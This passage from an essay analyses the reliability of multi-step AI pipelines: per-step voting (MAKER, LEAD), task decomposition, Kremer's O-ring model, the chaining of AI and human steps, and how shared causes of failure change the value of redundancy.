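In the five-step pipeline, where p is 0.9, a lead of two votes gives odds of 81 to 1 of a correct result at each step. The whole pipeline succeeds 94.0% of the time and uses about 12 calls on average. That is nearly as good as ten models with perfect selection, although here the results are selected by vote. A lead of three votes raises the success rate to 99.3% and uses about 19 calls.

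For a task of a million steps, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Each vote right 99% of the time | Each vote right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real contest) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 36.7% |
| 3 votes | 35.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99.0% | over 99.99% |

At 99% reliability and k = 3, the odds of a correct result at each step are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, so a million steps would produce about one error on average. Raising k to 4 makes errors 99 times rarer, while the average number of calls rises only from about 3.1 million to 4.1 million.

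This is why k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), so at 99% reliability one more vote makes up for a task 99 times as long. To complete s steps with probability t, the required lead is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up. The total number of calls then grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only a little faster than the task itself. Even at 90% reliability per vote, a lead of eight is enough to finish a million steps 97.7% of the time.

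### Why long subtasks make voting expensive

A designer could instead give each call m moves and vote on the whole block. Every move in the block then has to be right for the answer to count as a correct vote, which happens with probability pᵐ. Wrong blocks can go wrong at any move, so they scatter over many different answers and few of them match. They seldom outvote the right answer, but someone still has to pay for them. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole task as

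cost ≈ c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1))

where c is the price of generating one move. The pᵐ⁻¹ in the denominator makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. At 99% reliability, calls of 100 moves multiply the cost by 2.7 and calls of 1,000 moves by about 23,000, leaving aside small changes in the required lead.

The exponential growth starts slowly, however. Calls of ten moves cost only 9% more than single moves at 99% reliability, and 1% more at 99.9%. The cost rises sharply only once a typical block contains an error, so the formula is a stronger argument against very long subtasks than for the shortest possible ones. It also overstates the relative cost of long blocks by assuming that a ten-move call costs ten times as much as a one-move call, although ten separate calls must each read the instructions again. In other ways it understates that cost, because it assumes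 that a model stays equally reliable throughout a block and that the right answer competes with only one of the many possible wrong ones.

### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models on a random sample of moves. The error rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, so the researchers could predict the cost of the whole task. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that does not reason at length before answering. Another model, o3-mini, made fewer errors but would have cost much more. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gave k = 3.

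MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, since few moves needed more. This was a single run, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In two sample answers printed in the paper, the model took the first number in the third peg's list for the top disk, when the top disk was the last number, and so tried to move disk 13. One answer then listed that disk at the bottom of its new peg and the other listed it at the top, so MAKER counted them as different answers and split the votes for the same mistake. The right answer's lead grew as the researchers drew more samples, but it would have been smaller if the wrong answers had matched.

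Errors also coincided more often than they would if they were independent. An early test had not shown this, as no move went wrong in both of two runs over the same 10,000 moves. But with an error rate of about one in a thousand, independent runs would share an error in only about one in a hundred such tests, so the result could rule out only strong correlation. In the full task, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The count was much higher when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspect answers reduced it, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

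### A few hard steps can defeat the vote

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 194 moves right, but only a 40% chance on one more move, where it usually makes the same mistake. With k = 3, it would finish only 23% of the time, because the odds that the right move wins the vote on the hard step are (0.4/0.6)³. Putting the model's average accuracy of 99.6% into the formula would wrongly predict almost certain success. Requiring a lead of ten votes would cut the true figure to under 2%, because more voting makes the model more likely to settle on its most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

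In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The player swaps the two colours by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a winning strategy and each call made one move. A move needed a lead of three votes to win. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step up to 12 disks, which suits voting well. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but from n = 12 a few went wrong more than half the time.

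| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single answers | Voting on each move | With lookahead (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These are o4-mini's success rates. The puzzles are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk tower, so length does not explain why voting failed. This is even clearer from GPT-5.2's results with voting, where it solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16.

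The most common mistake was writing down the new position incorrectly. In a long run of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Such mistakes are less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this. If it worked, the best remedy for a hard step would be a better description of the task, which voting cannot provide.

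Their remedy, LEAD, gives each call slightly more to do. If several one-move answers agree, LEAD accepts the move. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD keeps only the plans that agree with the moves already made, then takes a vote among them on the next move. A model that fails when it starts from a position may succeed when it reaches that position from an earlier one. For o4-mini at n = 13, the success rate fell from 76% to 28% when the researchers removed the extra lookahead, and to 0% when they used only plans that started from the current position.

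The method uses more tokens, about 7.0 million per solution at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. It also depends on detecting disagreement between answers. At n = 17, GPT-5.2's answers agreed on a wrong move so often that it took 70 votes per step to find enough disagreement, which raised the total to 43.5 million tokens. Still, the results are evidence against making subtasks as small as possible. A call that handles only one move doesn't have to process a long history, but it also lacks the nearby moves that could reveal a mistake.

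Different steps were hard for different models, so a vote among several models might get some of those steps right, depending on how often the models make the same errors.

### Checks that cover several steps

Overlapping checks can also provide redundancy. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as many linked claims, each true or false, such as "this step of the proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims, and others test small groups of claims together. If a test of three proof steps passes, all three are valid. If it fails and two of the steps are known to be valid, the third must be faulty. So when one agent fails to answer, tests that include the same claim may supply the missing verdict.

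The mathematics comes from codes that recover lost data in communications. It predicts what share of claims a large network will leave unresolved, given how often agents abstain, tests fail to run and messages get lost. These problems have different effects, so reducing one is not a substitute for reducing another. Some groups of claims can also stay unresolved however many rounds of messages the agents exchange, because every test that might settle one claim in the group needs the answer to another claim in the group. The remedy is to add a test that connects the group to claims the network has already settled, and more copies of the existing agents would help less.

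This kind of redundancy suits software and formal proofs, where tests naturally cover several parts at once. But in the theory, every answer that arrives is correct and every failure is a missing answer. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that it does not cover confident errors or correlated failures. It therefore applies to timeouts and unreadable outputs, which a system can detect and retry anyway, but not to the kind of error that stopped the vote in Checkers Jumping.

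### Work without a fixed list of steps

The Towers of Hanoi suits step-level redundancy unusually well because the number of steps is known, the steps are all of the same kind, and each has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to isolate execution from planning, and ordinary code can already solve the puzzle. They also tried a version of MAKER that finds its own steps. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on them, and the process repeats on the parts. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit ones. This version doesn't need a ready-made list of steps, but arithmetic still has one right answer at every stage.

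*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the agent software company Lyzr, proposes voting at each step of business tasks such as processing financial documents and routing customer requests. Its proof requires that each step have a single correct output, that models err independently and less than half the time, and that wrong answers rarely coincide. Business tasks often don't meet these conditions. Extracting a date from an invoice may, but drafting a reply to a customer does not. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, a 14,700-fold improvement. Dividing its assumed 5% error rate by 3.4 per million, the standard target in Six Sigma quality control, gives the same improvement, so the figure may come from the formula and not from counting errors.

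In open-ended work, the steps change along the way. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that splits computer tasks into a graph of subtasks and revises the graph as it goes. On three of its four benchmarks, most tasks needed at least one revision. On one of them, the average graph grew from 2.1 subtasks to 4.3, largely because the system added retries. MAKER measured the reliability of each step in advance, but a designer can't do that if half of the steps don't exist yet.

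Splitting work also creates new places for it to fail. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this on 40 invented cross-border sales, each with a known tax treatment. Only the number of agents sharing the work changed, while the five subtasks, the tools and the model stayed the same. One agent doing all five subtasks under a coordinator got 72% of cases right, five narrow agents got 77%, and the two arrangements in between both got 83%. The single agent tended to make its first error when deciding which country's tax applied. With five agents, the first error tended to come in the last step, which combined the earlier answers to decide whether the seller or the buyer owed the tax.

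With so few cases, the middle arrangements did not beat the five agents by the margin Santos had set in advance. A single agent without a coordinator, given as many tokens as one of the middle arrangements, scored 6.5 points lower, which could also be chance. The arrangements differed more clearly when Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record into the work. Accuracy fell in all of them, and it fell most where the work was most divided. None of these agents had a backup, so the experiment tests only the effect of splitting the work. MAKER succeeded by combining splitting with voting, and splitting without voting makes the chain longer.

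Larger subtasks with a check after each may be more practical. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that divided most of 104 open-ended tasks into two to four parts, checked the results and repaired those that failed. Ninety-five tasks passed at the first attempt, and six of the other nine passed after repair. A result can pass the check and still be wrong, so these numbers don't measure the true success rate.

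Checking or voting on individual steps cannot fix a bad plan. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), models turned written instructions into a network of steps for software to follow. Dividing that job among several calls roughly halved the number of incomplete rules and almost eliminated formatting errors. But most of the methods tested hardly reduced the largest category of failures, steps in the wrong order, which made up 49.5% of the total. A language model sorted the failures into categories, so the shares are approximate. These results fit the finding from failed multi-agent runs that going back to just before an error often fails because the fault is in the plan.

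A shared plan can reverse the ranking of the two kinds of redundancy. Suppose the five-step pipeline needs a plan before it starts. Backups at every step all follow the same plan, so the plan is essential. Two whole attempts can each make their own. If plans and steps fail independently and the system can recognise a good final result, the success rates are:

| Plan is right | Each step is right | One plan, a backup for every step | Two whole attempts, each with its own plan |
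|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 76.1% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| 80% | 98% | 79.8% | 92.3% |

As models get better at carrying out steps, more of the remaining risk comes from the plan, so it becomes better to use extra calls on whole new attempts. When each step is 98% reliable, backing up individual steps is better only if the plan is right more than about 99% of the time.

The Barlow–Proschan principle, which compares copying the whole system with adding a backup for every component, still holds because the plan is also a component. But to use a backup plan this way, the system has to judge which plan is better before carrying out either. This favours running both attempts to the end when a finished result is easy to test but a plan is not, as with a program that must pass a set of tests.

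## When is it better to improve a component than to add another?

A developer can spend money on a second attempt at one step or a whole task, or could instead pay for a better model at a single step. The better choice depends on how weak that step is and how reliable the rest of the chain is.

### The weakest step

Suppose the pipeline's cleaning step succeeds only 70% of the time, while the other four steps succeed 99% of the time. If failures are independent and the system always recognises a right answer, the options compare as follows:

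| Change | Pipeline succeeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 67.2% |
| A second model for one of the 99% steps | 67.9% |
| A second 70% model for the cleaning step | 87.4% |
| One 95% model in place of the 70% model | 91.3% |

Duplicating the weak step adds thirty times as much as duplicating a strong one, and a better cleaning model adds even more.

In a chain with success rate R, raising step i's reliability pᵢ by one point raises the chain's success rate by R/pᵢ points. Improving the weakest step therefore gives the largest gain per point, here 0.96 points compared with 0.68 for a strong step. This difference is fairly small, and the weak step matters so much mainly because it can improve by 30 points, while each strong step can improve by only one. If adding a point of reliability takes more than about 1.4 times as many resources at the weak step as at a strong one, improving the strong step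 gives a larger gain for the same resources, but making one strong step perfect raises the chain's success rate only to 67.9%.

Duplicating a component helps less when the other steps are less reliable. If the other four steps each succeed 90% of the time, a second cleaning model raises the pipeline's success rate from 45.9% to 59.7%, a gain of 13.8 points instead of 20.2. The duplicate improves the cleaning step by the same amount, but the other steps now fail more often on well-cleaned data.

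To beat a duplicate, a better model has to clear a bar that rises steeply with the reliability of the model it replaces. If a model fails with probability f, two independent copies both fail with probability f², so the replacement must fail less often than that. The bar is lower if the system has to settle for a majority vote:

| Reliability of the present model | Replacement that equals two copies with perfect selection | Replacement that equals a majority vote of three copies |
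|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 99% | 97.2% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.97% |

Improving a component is most attractive at weak steps, where one moderately better model can outperform several copies of the current one. With majority voting, it takes fifteen independent models that are each right 70% of the time to match one that is right 95% of the time. If the copies tend to fail on the same tasks, voting helps less, and an even smaller improvement to the model can beat it.

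### Kremer's O-ring model

Economists have studied the same problem in human work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature caused one kind, the O-ring seals, to malfunction. Kremer argued that many products are just as vulnerable to a single mistake. For example, a company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

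In his model, a product requires n tasks with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is the amount of capital, such as machinery, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. The part in brackets is the product rule, with a broader meaning. A skill of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off the product's value. The formula therefore also fits pipelines in which a flawed step makes the result worse without making it useless.

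Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that several weak workers cannot replace one strong one. In his example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. The second assumption rules out backups, so a designer cannot use the model to decide whether to improve a component or duplicate it. The model does show where quality is worth most when duplication is impossible.

### Strong with strong, or strong with weak

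The main result follows from one derivative. Raising one worker's skill increases output at the rate

∂y/∂qᵢ = kᵅ × n × B × (the product of the other workers' skills)

Output rises faster with one worker's skill when the other workers are more skilled, which makes the workers complements. A firm whose other workers are strong therefore gains the most from one more strong worker and outbids other firms for that worker. In equilibrium, workers end up with colleagues of similar skill.

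The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose a designer has two models that each succeed on 90% of tasks and two that each succeed on 60%, and wants to build two systems of two models each. Each system receives 100 tasks, and failures are independent.

| Type of system | Strong with strong, weak with weak | One strong and one weak in each |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step chains | 81 + 36 = 117 successes | 54 + 54 = 108 successes |
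| Pairs of backups | 99 + 84 = 183 successes | 96 + 96 = 192 successes |

In the chains, grouping components of equal reliability produces 9 more successes than mixing them, but in the backup pairs it produces 9 fewer. If the reliabilities are a and b, the size of the difference per task is always (a − b)². Kremer pointed out this reversal. If an aircraft carries a second pilot in case the first one fails, it is best to pair the strongest pilots with the weakest.

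Unlike a strong worker, who can fill only one job at a time, the same strong model can run at every step. Designers are limited by money instead, and an expensive model earns back more of its price in a pipeline whose other steps are already good. Maximising total successes may also be the wrong aim, because grouping components of similar quality leaves one chain finishing only 36% of its tasks, which may be unacceptable to the people who depend on it.

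In Kremer's model, bottlenecks also reduce the value of good work elsewhere. If skill halves at two of the n tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from improving any other task. An upgrade that would have added 8 points to a pipeline's success rate now adds only 2. A designer who tests upgrades one at a time while the bottlenecks remain will therefore underestimate most of them.

Kremer also let firms choose how many tasks a product involves, and found that skilled workers should make the more complicated products. Adding an essential step with reliability q to a chain is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of a finished result by more than 1/q, before counting the cost of the step. A step that works 90% of the time must therefore raise that value by more than about 11%, and one that works 99% of the time by more than about 1%. An extra task here means another thing that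 can go wrong. Dividing the same work more finely doesn't add one, since a waiter's job can count as one task at 97% reliability or as three at about 99% each.

### Saving the best component for last

If workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it, the most skilled workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys everything that earlier stages put in. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable.

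The proof swaps two workers. Let pᵢ be the price of an item after stage i, which rises from stage to stage. If a later stage i has a worker with skill qᵢ, and an earlier stage j has a better worker with skill qⱼ, exchanging them changes their total income by

(pᵢ − pⱼ) × (qⱼ − qᵢ)

Both factors are positive, so the exchange always pays.

A chain of two model calls, one 90% reliable and the other 60%, succeeds 54% of the time in either order, but the order changes the number of calls needed. With the weaker model first, 100 tasks need 100 calls at the first step and 60 at the second, so 160 calls produce 54 results. With the stronger model first, the second step receives 90 tasks, so the same 54 results take 190 calls.

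This saving depends on catching failures immediately. If nobody notices an error until the end, every task goes through both steps, so 100 tasks take 200 calls in either order. Early errors can go unnoticed until late, as they did for the agent that built a website in the wrong folder. In such work, the early steps need better checks after them before changing the order can save any calls.

### Work that adds up

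Kremer's assumption about chefs does not hold for all work. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones such as gardening and house cleaning, where two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. He measures the supply of labour in foolproof work by adding up the workers' skill levels, so workers with a skill of 0.9 produce 90% as much as perfect ones before diminishing returns. In a two-step O-ring process they produce 81% as much, and the percentage falls with each added step. Jones calls the contrast deliberately stark and cites evidence that workers of different skill are good but imperfect substitutes.

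Some AI work is close to foolproof, in the sense that more attempts can make up for lower quality. Suppose a model writes test inputs for a program, and software discards the invalid ones at almost no cost. A model whose inputs are valid 45% of the time supplies as many valid inputs as one that is right 90% of the time if it is called twice as often. It is the better choice if it costs less than half as much per call. The same model would be a poor choice for writing the plan that every later step follows, because two mediocre plans are no substitute for a good one.

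How widely O-ring logic applies also depends on whether the process itself can change. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast on Kremer's paper, Benzell and Fradkin (2026) judged that the logic applies strongly within a single person's work, fairly strongly within a firm, and much less across an economy. A chip factory may need a thousand steps to go exactly right, but several kinds of vehicle can now reach space, each with its own weak links, so no single seal matters as much as it did in 1986. Fradkin also doubted that strong performers should always be grouped together, since the best basketball players are spread across teams. These are informal judgements, but the point about alternative routes agrees with the earlier finding that two attempts with different plans can beat backups that share one.

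### Automation that frees attention

Improving one step can also directly improve another if both draw on the same limited resource. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

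Because of this mechanism, even a machine that is worse than the worker can raise the quality of the whole. Suppose a person has six hours for three essential tasks. Each task succeeds 80% of the time with two hours of work, 90% with three and 97% with six. A machine can do any of the tasks, but succeeds only 75% of the time.

| Tasks given to the machine | Hours for each remaining task | All three tasks go right |
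|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 51.2% |
| One | 3 | 60.8% |
| Two | 6 | 54.6% |
| All three | – | 42.2% |

Giving up one task helps because the person can use the extra time to improve at two others, but giving up a second leaves too few tasks to benefit from that time. In an AI system, the shared resource might be a reviewer's attention or a fixed number of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

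The gain disappears if the freed time does not improve the remaining work. Benzell and Fradkin note that people may spend that time on leisure, and that by giving up a task they can lose knowledge they need for their other tasks. Fradkin gives the example of a podcast transcript, which is hard to correct for anyone who did not take part in the conversation.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly. This can happen simply because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose a chain has two steps that each succeed half the time, so it completes 25 of every 100 tasks. Upgrading one step to 90% raises this to 45, and upgrading both raises it to 81. If each upgrade costs as much as 25 completed tasks are worth, either one alone loses money but the two together make a profit, so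 a designer who considers each upgrade separately would reject both.

### Why a weaker AI step may still be chosen

In the models so far, each step's quality counts by itself. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the cost of checking. A person can do a step by hand, or can give it to AI and spend time writing the request and checking the answer. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability q, and the person repeats it until it succeeds, the expected time is t/q. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result, so the expected time for steps 1 to m is

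tₘ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

A longer unbroken AI sequence fails more often but needs only one check per attempt. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Choosing the faster method for each step separately means doing the first two by hand and giving the last to AI, which takes 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The person is much better than AI at the middle step, but doing it by hand would break the sequence of AI steps, and the first step would then need either 25 units of manual work or its own slow check. Using AI for the middle step is worthwhile despite its unreliability because the quick check at the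 end can then cover the first step too.

Checking a three-step result may take longer than checking one step, but the conclusion would hold even if it took twice as long, because the AI sequence would still need only 31.2 units. The conclusion depends much more on how well the person checks. In the model, the person always recognises a wrong result. If the person instead missed one wrong result in twenty, about 13% of the results accepted from the AI sequence would be wrong, compared with 0.6% when a person does the first two steps perfectly. The saving also depends on the retries being independent, since an AI that can do only 30% of the tasks will fail on the others however often the person asks.

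The order of the steps can determine whether AI is worth using at all. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two do not. If the two kinds alternate, the arrangement with the lowest total uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, they can share a check, and using AI for them lowers the total to 24.2.

Improvements in AI can therefore save little time until the model is good enough to change how the work is arranged, and then save much more. Demirer and colleagues consider an easy step, which AI completes with probability α, and a hard one, which it completes with probability α¹¹. When α is below 0.5, the person does both by hand. Above 0.5, AI does the easy step, and from about 0.92 it does both in one sequence. By their formulas, raising α by one percentage point saves about 0.05 units of time just below the upper threshold and about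 1.3 just above it.

### Evidence from jobs and business processes

Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions on two datasets. The first was O*NET, a US database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people use AI for, and had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. The second was a catalogue of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in order. It had no data on AI use, so the researchers gave each step the AI-use label of the most similar O*NET task.

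AI steps tended to come in runs, which averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most AI steps still stood alone. The result for business processes is also less independent than it looks, because neighbouring steps with similar wording may have received their labels from the same O*NET task.

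A sharper test compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and the same held for the task just after. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same group of occupations or the same kind of activity. In these comparisons, tasks two places away made almost no difference, which fits a theory about adjacent steps better than a general tendency for some jobs to use more AI.

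The evidence on whether scattered steps reduce AI use is mixed. In the business processes, AI use was lower where the steps that suit AI were more spread out, even after accounting for the number of such steps. In the occupations, the estimated effect was small and indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version that scattering lowers AI use at the level of jobs. In the October 2026 version, they suggest that the effect appears only where the order of the steps comes from real records.

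These are all associations, and adjacent tasks may simply suit AI for similar reasons. The data also do not show whether anyone checked the work between two AI steps. A run of three AI steps could be the unbroken sequence in the theory, or three separate requests whose answers a person read one by one.

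## How do shared causes of failure change the calculation?

The comparison so far between a better component and a second copy has assumed that the two copies fail independently. If they do, two 90% models together are as reliable as one 99% model. The pair is less reliable if both copies can fail for the same reason, such as a badly scanned page that both misread or an outage of a server that both run on. The more of their failures come from shared causes, the less reliable the pair is.

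### Chains gain what backups lose

Take two components with reliabilities p₁ and p₂. Let c be the covariance of their failures, meaning the rate at which both fail minus the rate at which both would fail if they were independent. Then

both fail: (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

both succeed: p₁p₂ + c

The same c appears in both lines. If each component fails a fixed number of times, moving two separate failures onto the same task leaves one more task on which both succeed. So when failures tend to happen together, a two-step chain succeeds more often than the product rule predicts, and a pair of backups succeeds less often, by the same number of percentage points. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves both results for AI agents. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) proves the equivalent result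 for the lifetimes of two components, where assuming independence always leads to errors of opposite sign in the chain and the backup set.

With three or more components, one of the two effects can occur without the other, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that each needs its own condition. A chain is more reliable than the product rule predicts if all its steps succeed together more often than the product of their reliabilities. A backup set is less reliable than the rule predicts if all its members fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

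Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, define a strong kind of positive dependence called association. Components are associated if any two quantities that never decrease when a component improves have a covariance of zero or more. Huseby and Dahl, in a reliability course at the University of Oslo, prove that, for associated components, assuming independence never overestimates the reliability of a chain and never underestimates that of a backup set. Components that fail only from their own independent faults and from shared events are associated.

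### One event that hits several components

Suppose each component fails on 10% of tasks, and 2 of those 10 points come from a shared event, such as an outage or a corrupt file, that makes every component fail at once. On the other 98% of tasks, the components fail independently at some rate a. For the total to come to 10%,

0.02 + 0.98 × a = 0.10

which makes a about 8.16%. Two backups then both fail with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816², or 2.65%, so the pair succeeds 97.3% of the time and not 99%. A five-step chain struck by one such event succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.9184⁵, which is 64.0% and not 59.0%.

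Here the pair fails 2.7 times as often as it would if failures were independent. This ratio grows as components improve. If each component fails on only 1% of tasks and a fifth of those failures are shared, the pair fails on 0.21% of tasks, about 20 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A single replacement would then need to be only 99.8% reliable, rather than 99.99%, to match the pair. Adding many more copies would barely help, because the shared event makes them all fail. If that event causes a fifth of each component's failures, no number of copies can reduce the failure rate below a fifth of a single component's.

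Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming. The beta factor is still the default way to model common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. The paper uses 20%, the value in the example above, for poorly separated components. Copies of one language model share their whole design, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies failed a task, both failed it 90% of the time.

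The beta-factor model assumes that a shared event makes the whole group fail, but a misleading question might cause only three models out of five to answer wrongly. The alpha-factor model allows for such partial failures by recording what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that this is difficult in practice because engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how many fail together.

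### Causes shared by a step or by the whole pipeline

A pipeline with backups contains both structures, so its success rate depends on which components share a cause of failure. Two cleaning models might both misread an unusual file format that doesn't affect the sorting models. An outage at a provider that runs all the models would stop every step at once. The table compares these cases for the five-step pipeline. Each component fails on 10% of tasks in every case. When failures aren't independent, a shared event accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points.

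| Arrangement | Independent failures | A separate shared cause at each step | One shared cause for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pipeline | 59.0% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Two whole pipelines | 83.2% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| A backup for every step | 95.1% | 87.4% | 94.8% |
| Unlimited copies of every step | 100% | 90.4% | 98.0% |

Shared causes do the most damage when each step has its own. Each of the five causes makes 2% of tasks fail however many copies the step has, so even unlimited copies succeed at most 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. Three copies of every step bring the pipeline to 90.1%, so further copies would help very little. Removing the shared causes while keeping just two copies of each step would raise the success rate to 96.7%.

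A single event that affects every component does less harm, because it ruins only 2% of tasks. It also makes two whole pipelines more reliable than they would be if failures were independent. The pipelines sometimes fail together, but failures within each pipeline are concentrated in fewer tasks, and in this case the second effect is larger. An estimate that assumes independence can therefore be too high or too low for a system with both chains and backups.

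### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

If nobody knows how failures overlap, the reliabilities of the components still set limits. The five-step pipeline succeeds at most 90% of the time, when all its steps fail on the same tasks, and at least 50% of the time, when no two steps do. Two backups range from 90%, when they always fail together, to 100%, when they never do. For components with reliabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general limits are

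chain: from max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) to the lowest pᵢ

backup set: from the highest pᵢ to min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because some pattern of failures reaches each end.

Voting has a worse lower limit than a backup set. Three models that are each 90% reliable produce a total of 30 failures per 100 tasks, and a 2-of-3 vote is wrong when at least two models fail on the same task. That could happen on as many as 15 tasks, so the vote is right between 85% and 100% of the time, and at worst is less reliable than a single model.

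The bounds also show how little redundancy guarantees by itself. With a backup at every step, the five-step pipeline could succeed anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. The backups raise the upper limit but not the lower one, because each backup might fail on exactly the same tasks as the model it backs up.

For long chains, the lower bound is uninformative unless the steps are very reliable. It reaches zero once the steps' failure rates add up to 100%, which happens when the average reliability of n steps is 1 − 1/n or less. That threshold is 75% for four steps, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The product rule gives a ten-step workflow with 90% reliable steps a 35% chance of finishing, but the actual chance could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

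### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

To narrow these limits, someone has to measure how components fail together. The usual measure is pairwise error correlation, but it cannot determine the co-failure rate of three or more components. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with a small example. Consider two groups of three models, and suppose that each row of the table describes a quarter of all tasks:

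| Share of tasks | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | All three right | All three wrong |
| 25% | Only model A right | Only model A wrong |
| 25% | Only model B right | Only model B wrong |
| 25% | Only model C right | Only model C wrong |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time, and any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time. Since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet group X never fails completely, while group Y does so on a quarter of tasks. Here is how each group would perform in the three basic arrangements, next to three fully independent models:

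| Arrangement | Group X | Independent models | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| All three needed | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Group X beats independent models both as a backup set and as a chain, which is impossible with only two components. But it does very badly under majority voting, because on three quarters of tasks two wrong models outvote a right one. So a designer who knew every pairwise correlation would still not know which group to choose, and the choice would also depend on how the system uses the models' outputs.

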